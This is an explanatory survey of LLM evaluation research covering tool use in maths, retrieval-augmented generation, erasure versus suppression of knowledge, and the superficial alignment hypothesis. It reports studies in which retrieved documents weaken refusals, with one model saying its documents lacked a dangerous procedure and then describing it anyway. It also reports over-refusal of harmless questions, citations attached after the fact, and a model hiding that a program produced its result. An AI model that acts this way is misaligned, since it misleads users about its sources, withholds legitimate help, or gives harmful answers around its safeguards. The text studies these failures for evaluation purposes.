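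All these measures apply to the written solution, which may omit some of the model's reasoning. Models such as o4-mini and GPT-5 reason at length before they reply, and could derive a result but mention only the program that confirmed it. Tool access would then have changed only the presentation. An evaluator could ask the model to prove its answer without further tool calls. Success would show that the model could produce a proof, but not that it had used one the first time.

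### Calls that only confirm an answer

In *Beyond Accuracy: Unveiling Inefficiency Patterns in Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that models often waste computation by calling a tool after they have already solved the problem. In one example, a player picks four numbers from ten and wins a prize if at least two match the four drawn. Qwen3-235B-Thinking had to find the probability that a winning player had matched all four. It counted 90 draws with two matches, 24 with three and one with four, and arrived at 1/115. It then wrote a program that repeated the calculation and returned the same result.

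Su and colleagues classed a tool call as confirmatory if the model had written an answer before running any code. This happened in 81% of Qwen3-235B-Instruct's runs on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. Those runs used 1.77 times as much computation as the others, partly because the model had written out a solution before making the call. The model's instructions may help explain why confirmatory calls were so common. For another benchmark, the researchers told the models that they must verify all calculations with Python, and a similar instruction here would have made confirmatory calls almost inevitable.

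A confirmatory call leaves the original reasoning in place, which is nearly the opposite of myopia. It may waste computation, but it can also catch a mistake. The number of calls alone is therefore a poor measure of how much a model relies on its tool.

A check is useful only if the model also acts on the result. Xu and colleagues found that open models often don't. On the distance problem, one model reasoned that $d^2$ was 18, received the correct value of 17 from its program, and still answered 18. Such cases made up at least 15% of the errors for every model and test they analysed. This is compatible with the evidence of overreliance, because Xu and colleagues looked at wrong answers and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues at correct ones. The remedy Xu and colleagues propose uses the probabilities of the tokens in the model's code to measure confidence, then tells the model to accept the result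 or think again. It raised average accuracy by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

### Remedies for overreliance

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints, and to derive the solution mathematically. The other was direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the other. The model wrote the preferred solutions with the extra sentence in its prompt. It then made the rejected ones by rewriting parts of these solutions to rely on the program's output, while keeping the results the same.

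| GPT-4.1 with interpreter | Correct answers | Missing steps | Step-checker score | Preferred to the ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 27.0% | 49.9% | 85.9 | – |
| Extra sentence in prompt | 25.1% | 49.4% | 82.9 | 52.7% |
| Preference training | 27.6% | 46.6% | 83.3 | 58.2% |

The extra sentence had little effect on missing steps and lowered accuracy by 1.9 points. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which prompts that discourage tool use also reduce calls on hard tasks that require them.

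Preference training did better, reducing missing steps by more than three points. It also raised accuracy by six problems in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests" for the rejected solutions in the training pairs, so the model may partly have learned to avoid those phrases. The fall in missing steps suggests that it also wrote fuller arguments. Both remedies lowered the step-checker score, which either means that the extra reasoning contained more mistakes or is another sign that the checker is unreliable.

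### When a correct number is enough

For some tasks, it makes sense to rely on the program even more. In *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write a brief plan and then do all further reasoning in code. It averaged 78.1% on five sets of competition problems, compared with 65.0% for the original model working in text and 73.8% for a model with the same starting point that alternated between text and code. In 99.2% of its attempts, the final answer appeared in the interpreter's output. An engineer who needs only a reliable number could reasonably choose this model, if the program searches the right range with enough precision.

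A proof has to meet a different standard, because every step must be both correct and justified. Removing the interpreter does not ensure this. Pandit and colleagues had mathematicians check solutions from models without tools, and although more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, only 4 of its 72 solutions had no faulty step. The reasoning also matters to students, since the answer of 43 cells is of little use to someone trying to learn why the king cannot visit 44.

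An auditor needs to know which parts of an answer came from a program, and needs to see the code and its output as well as the final text. With these, a program can make an answer easier to check, since rerunning a short script can take less work than checking several pages of algebra. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues found that weaker models often revealed their reliance on a program with phrases such as "one numerically finds", while GPT-5 tended to replace a derivation with the program's results without saying so.

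## What retrieved documents change

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question, pastes the best matches into the prompt, and asks the model to answer using them. The search may compare words, as the widely used BM25 formula does, or use a neural network to compare meanings. Many systems also tell the model to cite the passages it used.

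A retrieved passage can affect the answer in three ways. If a student asks the homework helper when the school library closes, the passage supplies an answer the model cannot know. If the school's textbook gives a different date for a battle than the one the model learned, the passage may override the learned date. If the student asks for the capital of Germany, the model would have answered "Berlin" anyway, and the passage may only add a citation. The reader cannot tell which of these happened, because all three replies look like a statement with a source.

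### Four tests with documents

A simple way to test whether an answer depends on retrieved documents is to remove them and ask again. *ProvenAI* (2026) does this for each source and checks whether the answer or the citations change. It separately checks whether the answer is right and whether the citations match the expected sources. If the model can no longer answer, the documents probably supplied the answer. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned it in training or found it in another passage.

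Removing all the documents also shortens the prompt and usually changes its instructions, because an instruction to use only the documents no longer makes sense. Replacing them with random documents keeps the rest of the prompt the same, much as a no-op tool does in a test of tool use. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, told eleven models to answer 445 harmless questions using only the documents provided, which were first passages that contained the answer and then random ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 1.9%, but Phi-3-Medium's fell only from 63.6% to 28.8%, so Phi must have answered many questions from memory despite the instruction. Claude probably could also have answered many from memory but followed the instruction.

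To test whether a model can use a document, regardless of search quality, the evaluator can supply one that is certain to contain the answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), five open-weight models correctly answered between 3.6% and 9.6% of a set of harmless questions without documents, and between 82.4% and 91.9% when given a document containing the answer.

When the model already knows a fact and the document agrees, none of these tests can show whether the answer came from the document or from memory. To find out, the evaluator has to change the fact in the document. Suppose the model and a passage both give 1966 as the year a bridge opened. The evaluator changes the year in the passage to 1985 and asks again. If the model answers 1985, it took the year from the passage. If it answers 1966, it either relied on memory alone or used the remembered year despite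 reading the passage.

*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage with a different invented value in each, and asks the same question about both. Because the model has never seen either value, an answer that changes with the copy must come from the passage. This is a useful refinement, although the paper's method stores documents in adapters instead of the prompt. *MemoReason* (2026) warns against comparing real documents with an unrelated set of fictitious ones, because one set may be harder. It builds both sets from the same templates, so that the structure of the documents and the logic of the questions stay the same.

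### When a document contradicts the model's memory

Estimates vary widely on how often models follow a document that contradicts their memory. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in existing passages, and the models kept their original answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and the models adopted it about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the gap to coherence, since a passage with one swapped name still contains details that fit the original answer. That is plausible, but the studies also tested models from different years.

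In a new experiment, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and put one false sentence in front of each. In another version, the user presented the false sentence after the model had given its own answer. For 100 of the questions, Venkata also tested a version with an instruction to the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

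| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When given only the sentence, most of the models repeated its false answer almost every time. Without a document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 62%, so they did not always know the correct answer. But even on the one-third of questions whose subjects were most viewed on Wikipedia, Claude gave the false answer 98.7% of the time.

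Models were less likely to give up well-known facts once they had stated them. After stating its answer, Claude switched to the false one on 95.3% of the questions about the least-viewed subjects and 71.7% of those about the most-viewed. The extra resistance may not be due only to having already answered, because the prompt in this version also included a statement that a new source disagreed.

The last column suggests that much of this deference is a response to the instructions in the prompt. Claude and GPT-5.5 rarely gave the false answer when told to rely on their own knowledge, so they could still use that knowledge despite the false sentence. Measurements of how often documents override a model's memory therefore also depend on the instruction given with the documents.

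A model's memory can also be inconsistent before it is given any document. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes conflicts within memory, which arise when the training texts contradict each other about a fact, for instance because it is disputed or has changed. An evaluator should therefore ask each question several times without a document, to check that the model has a stable answer to override. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a slight change in the degree of conflict can cause components inside the network that favour the document to favour memory instead, or the reverse.

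### Whether the cited passage produced the answer

A citation suggests both that the source supports the statement and that the statement came from the source. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* if the document also helped cause it. If a model answers from memory and then attaches a document that agrees, which they call *post-rationalisation*, the citation is correct but not faithful.

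They looked for it in Command R+, a model that Cohere designed for RAG. After the model had answered a question, they took a short phrase for which it had cited a source, such as "Emperor Penguin", pasted it without explanation at the end of a different document, and asked the question again. A bare phrase supports nothing, so the model had no good reason to cite that document for it. But when the model repeated the phrase in its new answer, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

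Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, but their experiment measures how often the model cites a planted phrase, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The result may also be partly due to Cohere's procedure, in which the model writes an answer without citations before producing the version with them.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) estimates how often models cite passages for claims that come from memory. Six models answered 800 questions, each supplied with five retrieved passages. Where an answer and the passages shared a number, often a year, the researchers replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked again. If the model still gave the original number, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

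| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four largest models cited sources about as often for claims from memory as for claims from the passages, even though the passages now contained a different number. Most of the citations for claims from memory would have looked correct with the original passages.

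The size of the problem depends on how one measures it. Qwen2.5-7B kept the original year 4.6% of the time when the false year was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. Some of the answers "from memory" therefore probably came after the model had processed the passage and rejected it as implausible. Qwen2.5-14B often gave both years and added a warning that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these 140 answers as coming from the passages. If one leaves them out, the model's rate of keeping the original year rises from 13.3% to 20%.

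A mistake in an earlier version of the experiment roughly doubled the rates. The researchers had altered the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model that read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics" appeared to have remembered it.

Removing the passages and altering them can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a citation is genuine. Of 425 claims by Qwen2.5-7B, the model could produce the number without any passages for 220, but for 191 of those 220 it adopted the false number when the passages were altered. A removal test would classify these 191 citations as decoration because the model gives the same answer without the passages, while an altered-fact test would classify them as genuine because the passages determined the answer. Evaluators should remove the passages to find out whether retrieval adds information, and alter them to find out whether an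 error in a source would reach the user.

Most automatic checks test only whether the cited passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues tried a standard classifier of this kind on the altered passages. It averaged 0.51 at telling claims from memory apart from claims from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They argue that such checks are bound to fail because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This argument is convincing for the original passages, but it cannot explain their result, because the altered passages no longer agreed with the model's memory. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claimed number, so a simple text search would have exposed them all. The classifier seems to have been poor at detecting changed numbers.

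The best method compared the model's probabilities for the number with and without the passages, and scored 0.79. Even so, at most 45% of the claims it flagged came from memory, so most of the warnings would have been false alarms.

When several agents work on a report, an unsupported claim can end up attributed to a reputable source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes an agent that invented a procedure and commands for a cloud service and cited the service's real documentation, which did not contain them. In another case, an agent's notes contained a fabricated claim with real links attached. The final report summarised the notes accurately, so a check of that step found no error.

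### Answering when the documents are not enough

If neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answer, the model should decline to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether retrieval makes models less likely to decline. They call the documents sufficient if they contain enough information for a definite answer. For example, a passage that mentions only that Ali lives in Paris is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the passage sufficient.

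Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. A lower rate can be appropriate, because the documents often supply the missing answer. It is unclear which questions these rates cover. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time. But Claude answered about 64% of FreshQA correctly with documents, so it cannot also have declined 52% of it. The rates with documents may cover only the questions whose documents were insufficient.

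Separating the questions by whether the documents were sufficient to answer them is more informative. Joren and colleagues did this by hand for 115 difficult questions.

| Model and documents | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o, sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4o, insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
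| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

When given documents that were insufficient to answer the question, Claude and Gemini gave a wrong answer more than a third of the time. The table does not include results for the same 52 questions without documents, so it is unclear whether the documents caused these errors. Results for a smaller model, Mistral 7B, suggest that documents can help overall. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, documents reduced the share it declined to answer from 29.8% to 11.8%. Correct answers rose from 6.6% to 28.8%, and wrong ones fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. With documents, Mistral may still have wrongly answered some questions that it had sensibly declined without them.

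Making a system decline whenever its documents are insufficient would lose many correct answers. On standard tests, the leading models got 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient documents right, by recalling the answer from training, guessing between two options, or combining part of a passage with information from training. Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency of the documents and the model's confidence to decide when to answer. Among the questions answered, the share answered correctly rose by 2 to 10 percentage points. They also trained Mistral on examples in which a fifth of the answers were "I don't know", but it then declined less often than before, about 2% of the time.

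### Unsafe answers from safe documents

An and colleagues found that language models are often less safe when they answer from an encyclopedia than when they answer from memory. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, first without documents and then with five paragraphs from Wikipedia. A separate model judged whether each reply was unsafe. Eight of the eleven gave markedly more unsafe replies with the documents. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed least among the safe models that could use documents well, and stayed at around 1%.

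Harmful content in the documents explains only part of the increase. An and colleagues classed 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs as safe. With these, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time, compared with 31.5% for the unsafe sets. Because safe sets were much more common, they accounted for 82% of its unsafe replies. In some of these replies, the model put harmless information to a harmful use, for example by turning a description of a police method into advice on evading it. In others, it added harmful details from memory, despite an instruction to use only the documents.

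The experiment may have exaggerated the role of safe documents in two ways. An and colleagues marked a document as unsafe only if two model judges agreed, so the "safe" sets include any that only one judge flagged. They also changed the instructions when they added the documents. They tested random documents only with harmless questions, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the changed prompt.

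*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared five models on their own with agents that decided for themselves when to search Wikipedia or the web. In one test, Gemma 3 4B refused 88% of harmful requests on its own, 63% as a Wikipedia agent and 61% as a web agent. Instructing both agents to consider ethics and safety before searching and answering raised their refusal rates to 79%.

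In a test of social bias, running Llama 3.2 3B as a Wikipedia agent reduced refusals more than editing its weights to stop it refusing. The model refused 80% of the prompts on its own, 74% after the edit, and 50% as an agent with its original weights.

A single retrieved document produced most of the change, and better search did not increase it. Yu and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens a model's safeguards. However, their agents received new instructions as well as documents, and the main experiments do not include an agent that searched and got nothing back, which would have helped to separate the two effects. They themselves suggest that instructions to search and answer may crowd out the instructions to be safe.

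### Separating the topic from the answer

Indira Saravanan and Fraser designed their benchmark to test which property of the documents matters. They used 346 harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere on Wikipedia. Each of five models answered them without documents, with random harmless documents, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with a document that contained the answer. The table shows how often the models answered correctly. The last column gives their accuracy on harmless questions when the documents contained the answer.

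| Model | No documents | Random | On topic | Answer included | Harmless questions, answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% | 87.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% | 82.4% |

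An accurate reply is not necessarily harmful, so three safety classifiers also rated the replies, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two flagged it. Fewer replies counted as harmful than as accurate. Some of the accurate replies described historical events. Others gave detailed methods but said they were for educational purposes, which may have caused the classifiers to miss them.

The results support An and colleagues on several points. All five models gave the most harmful replies when a document contained the answer, even though the documents came from an ordinary encyclopedia. Phi and Llama were the safest models both without documents and when documents contained the answer. Qwen, however, was the third safest without documents but the least safe when documents contained the answer or were on the same topic.

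Qwen also gave more harmful replies with on-topic documents than with none, which fits the idea that harmless documents can lead a model to reveal harmful information it learned in training. When asked about one dangerous procedure without documents, it refused. With on-topic documents, it replied that they did not contain the answer, then described the procedure anyway. With random documents, it replied only that they did not contain the answer. On-topic documents raised the number of correct answers by only about five, so many of the additional harmful replies may have been wrong or incomplete.

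For most of the other models, harmless documents did not have this effect. The share of harmful replies from Gemma, Llama and Ministral was about the same with on-topic documents as with none, or lower, and Phi's was only slightly higher. This conflicts with the broad increase that An and colleagues found with safe documents. The results may differ because An and colleagues' safe documents sometimes contained useful parts of an answer, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose on-topic documents that did not contain the answer. The two studies also used different models and judges, so this explanation is a guess.

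Random documents produced the fewest harmful replies in every model. This is evidence against the view that any added text weakens a model's safeguards. The result does not rule out an effect of the agent instructions that Yu and colleagues used, because the benchmark supplies documents directly instead of having the model search for them. The benchmark also has only one run per condition, and it excludes commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

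### Unwilling to answer or unable to find the answer

Gemma answered 25.7% of the harmful questions correctly without documents and only 2.0% with random ones. It most likely looked for the answer in the documents and reported that it was not there. It had not lost the knowledge or adopted stricter ethical standards. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had a model sort the refusals by the reason given. Refusals citing missing information generally became more common with on-topic documents and more common still with random ones. When they asked Phi about a violent method without documents, it called the request inappropriate, but with random documents it replied that the documents did not mention the subject.

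A model may decline a request because of its refusal policy or only because it lacks the answer. Counting refusals treats both as equally safe, but a model that only lacks the answer may well give it when the search finds a better document. Evaluators can tell the two cases apart by supplying the answer, because a model following its policy should still refuse, while one that lacked the information can now reply.

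A model can also fail a harmful question because it cannot use the document, and the harmless questions help to check for this. When the answer was supplied, Phi answered 91.9% of the harmless questions correctly but only 41.0% of the harmful ones, so it was probably withholding many answers that it could have given. Qwen scored 82.4% on the harmless questions and 82.9% on the harmful ones, which shows no sign of withholding. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so these gaps measure withholding only roughly.

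An and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, an older model, seemed safe because it was bad at using the documents it was given. It gave few unsafe replies when it had documents. But of the harmless questions whose answers were in those documents, it declined 22.2% and answered only 42.5% correctly. A version that used the documents better might have given more unsafe replies.

### Refusing harmless questions

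Harmful text in the documents can also make a model refuse a harmless question. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, call this over-refusal. They paired harmless questions from fields such as medicine, chemistry and law with three, five or seven passages, and varied the number and position of the harmful passages. Llama 3.1 8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, and refused more often as the number of harmful ones grew.

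Some of these refusals may have been failures to find an answer. The models had instructions to use only the passages, and a set of only harmful passages is unlikely to answer a harmless question. The model that classified the replies was told to count a refusal only when the other model was unwilling to answer, not when it was unable to, but that is hard to judge from a short reply. Harmless passages that lack the answer would be a suitable control. If Llama declined just as often with those, the harmful content would not be the cause.

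In Maskey and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B refused about half of the harmless questions. They reduced this rate to 4.3% by adding a vector to the model's internal states that pushed them towards the states produced by harmless questions it had answered. Their main results cover only harmless questions, so they do not show whether the model would still refuse harmful ones after this change. This matters because, in RAG-Safety-Bench, the unmodified model correctly answered 41.3% of the harmful questions when a document contained the answer.

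## How to tell missing knowledge from unexpressed knowledge

If the homework helper cannot say who first proved a theorem, its weights may lack the name, or they may contain it but the prompt may have failed to elicit it. Giving the model a document that contains the answer shows whether it will repeat the answer, but not whether it already knew it. Sampling many answers to the same question (pass@k) can sometimes distinguish the two cases, but a model can fail every time at something that a different prompt or a little training would make easy.

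The distinction matters most when a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge. *Erasure* removes the information from the model, whereas *suppression* only keeps it out of the answer. Similarly, when a model gains an ability during post-training, the training may have taught the ability or only made an existing one usable.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that post-training only teaches it which formats to use with users. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, where "alignment" means post-training in general, not just training for safety. If they are right, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training.

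To test this, they trained a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. They then showed people the model's replies to 300 new prompts next to those of other systems. People found its reply at least as good as GPT-4's for 43% of the prompts. The model also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples. None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation with several turns, yet the model could hold one. Adding 30 such conversations to the training set made it much better at this, although so few could hardly have taught it to converse from nothing.

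However, people who compare two replies respond to style as well as content, so this test favours the hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, measured accuracy on tasks such as maths and multi-step questions instead. Style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning kept getting better. Performance $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ according to a power law:

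$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

If $b$ were 10, for example, ten times as many examples would raise performance by about 26%.

This is good evidence that post-training changes more than format, but weaker evidence that it adds knowledge. A model that can already do everything a solution requires may solve the problem in only 30% of attempts, and may need thousands of examples to reach 90%.

### Comparing two models token by token

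*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin et al., 2023) was an early attempt to observe directly how post-training changes a model. It compared post-trained models with their *base models*, which have only been through pretraining. The post-trained model first answers a question with greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer up to that point, then check where it ranks the post-trained model's next token. The position is *unshifted* if that token ranks first, *marginal* if it ranks second or third, and *shifted* if it ranks lower.

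The two models agreed on the top token at most positions, and Lin and colleagues found that most of the shifts were in stylistic tokens. They also wrote a fixed prompt that made base models behave much more like assistants without further training. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* used examples and hints to get replies from base models that were as similar to post-trained models' replies as those replies were to each other. But the hints described the content of the reply, so they may have supplied some of the information that the base model seemed to have.

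Counting tokens can hide a change in meaning. Two 200-token replies can share 99.5% of their tokens even though one says "Yes" and the other says "No." The base model also continues text that the post-trained model wrote, which makes each next token easier to predict. For example, once the reply says that 2,021 is 43 times, it is easy to predict 47.

Ranks also don't show how reliable a model is. Suppose the correct token is the base model's first choice at ten critical positions, with a probability of 0.6 each time. The method counts all ten positions as unshifted, but a decoder that samples would draw all ten correct tokens only about 0.6% of the time.

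A recent application shows that the number of shifted tokens is a poor guide to their effect. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems into reasoning problems in ordinary prose and trained three models on them in two ways. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, 78.9% of positions were unshifted, 15.6% marginal and 5.5% shifted. After reinforcement learning, 95.1% were unshifted, 4.8% marginal and 0.2% shifted. Yet in the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning raised the average maths score by 4.8 points and supervised fine-tuning by only 0.8. The models had been post-trained before the experiment, so these figures describe a later stage of training than the one in the hypothesis.

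Even tokens that look like style can matter. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied the method to a model trained to reason at length. An ordinary assistant and its base model disagreed less and less as a reply went on. The reasoning model still disagreed with much smaller non-reasoning models on about 30% of tokens late in the reply, and Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not as superficial as following instructions. The difference in size may contribute to this disagreement, but it cannot be the only cause, because a small reasoning model agreed with the large one throughout.

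The disputed tokens were often words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively", mostly at the start of a sentence. A list of stylistic tokens would include them all, but "wait" can also begin the check that corrects a wrong answer.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "knowledge", which the hypothesis leaves undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace it with something one can measure. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it may use the model. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the *task complexity* is

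$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ with access to the model. The program can contain a prompt, examples to train the model on, or the weights of an adapter, and all of these count towards its length. The model itself and standard software libraries do not count.

The researchers used the model to compress the prompts and examples. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the program's size.

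In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it. Some researchers had pointed to how few examples a model needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to what a prompt can do. These arguments can all be compared by program length, because each approach is a way of finding a short program.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. A few hundred bytes cannot hold the rules of arithmetic, the English language and the answers to more than a thousand test problems, so most of what the task requires must already have been in the model.

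Post-training made the necessary programs much shorter. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its best GSM8K score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on an instruction-following test. For the post-trained version, anything beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference, a reduction of roughly 500-fold for GSM8K and 2,500-fold for instruction following. The pretrained version of a smaller model, SmolLM3, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best maths score.

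Post-training also raised the best scores, with SmolLM3's in maths rising from 58.4% to 82.8%. We can't tell from this whether the pretrained model was incapable of the higher score or the researchers did not find the right program. A shorter program also doesn't show that post-training only uncovered what the model already knew, because post-training adds information to the weights that the program then no longer has to supply. Both models' post-training data included the training examples for both tests, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the effect.

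The measure describes how easy it is to get a given level of performance from a model. It does not settle which changes are superficial, because nobody has a principled way to choose the maximum program length for a superficial change or the score at which a task counts as solved. Vergara-Browne and colleagues choose neither threshold and instead report the whole curve of lengths and scores. They reply to Raghavendra and colleagues that a short program may reach a good score while a slightly better score requires far more information, so continued gains are compatible with their version of the hypothesis.

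The lengths are also only upper limits, because no algorithm can calculate the true minimum in general and a shorter program may always exist. They depend heavily on how the model is adapted. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen and colleagues (2025) counted knowledge as superficial if a model could express it after changes to its last layer alone, and found that maths reasoning needed more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues show that adapting a model this way produces programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to limit "superficial" to what the last layer can extract.

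A short program can contain knowledge that the model lacks. If the prompt includes the 26-byte sentence "The library closes at 6 pm", the homework helper can answer every question about when the library closes. The hypothesis is therefore about tasks that would require a long program without the model. Estimating the length of that program is much harder, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not attempt it. Length also doesn't measure importance, since an instruction to give the opposite of every answer is very short.

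### Reading a model's internal states

Researchers can also look for the information inside the model. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called an internal state, for every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on these states to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new inputs and the model's own answers don't, the states contain information that the answers lack.

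Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used probes to study six base models and their post-trained versions. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and summaries of textbook chapters. Laubrock scored each text by comparing the probabilities of the words for "AI" and "human" instead of counting the models' one-word replies.

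To measure how well the scores separate the two groups, take one AI text and one human text at random. The probability that the AI text has the higher "AI" score is called the AUC. Laubrock converts it into *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure of sensitivity from the psychology of perception:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on the standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. A d′ of 0 means chance, 1 means that the AI text gets a higher "AI" score than the human text 76% of the time, and a negative value means that human texts tend to get the higher scores. A general preference for answering "human" does not affect d′, because it shifts all the scores equally.

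The probes separated the texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Most of the models' own answers were close to chance or below it. Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), enough to reduce the AI text's share of wins from 50% (chance) to about 41%. Some changes were much larger, such as Gemma 3 12B's fall from 1.64 to 0.68 on the textbook summaries, which is a fall from 88% to 68% of wins.

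Sensitivity fell on average, but not in every comparison. With the original prompt, it fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, but only 8 of the 18 showed a decline under all three wordings that Laubrock tried. Users might not have noticed the decline, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts.

Good probe results also need caution, because they do not show that the model has worked anything out or that any later step uses the information. Classifiers that used only word frequencies separated the texts at least as well as the probes did. So did a probe on the chat messages that used only the numbers representing each word before the first layer (d′ = 1.48). A probe can therefore detect information that merely passes through the model with the words of the prompt.

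### When post-training repaired the answers

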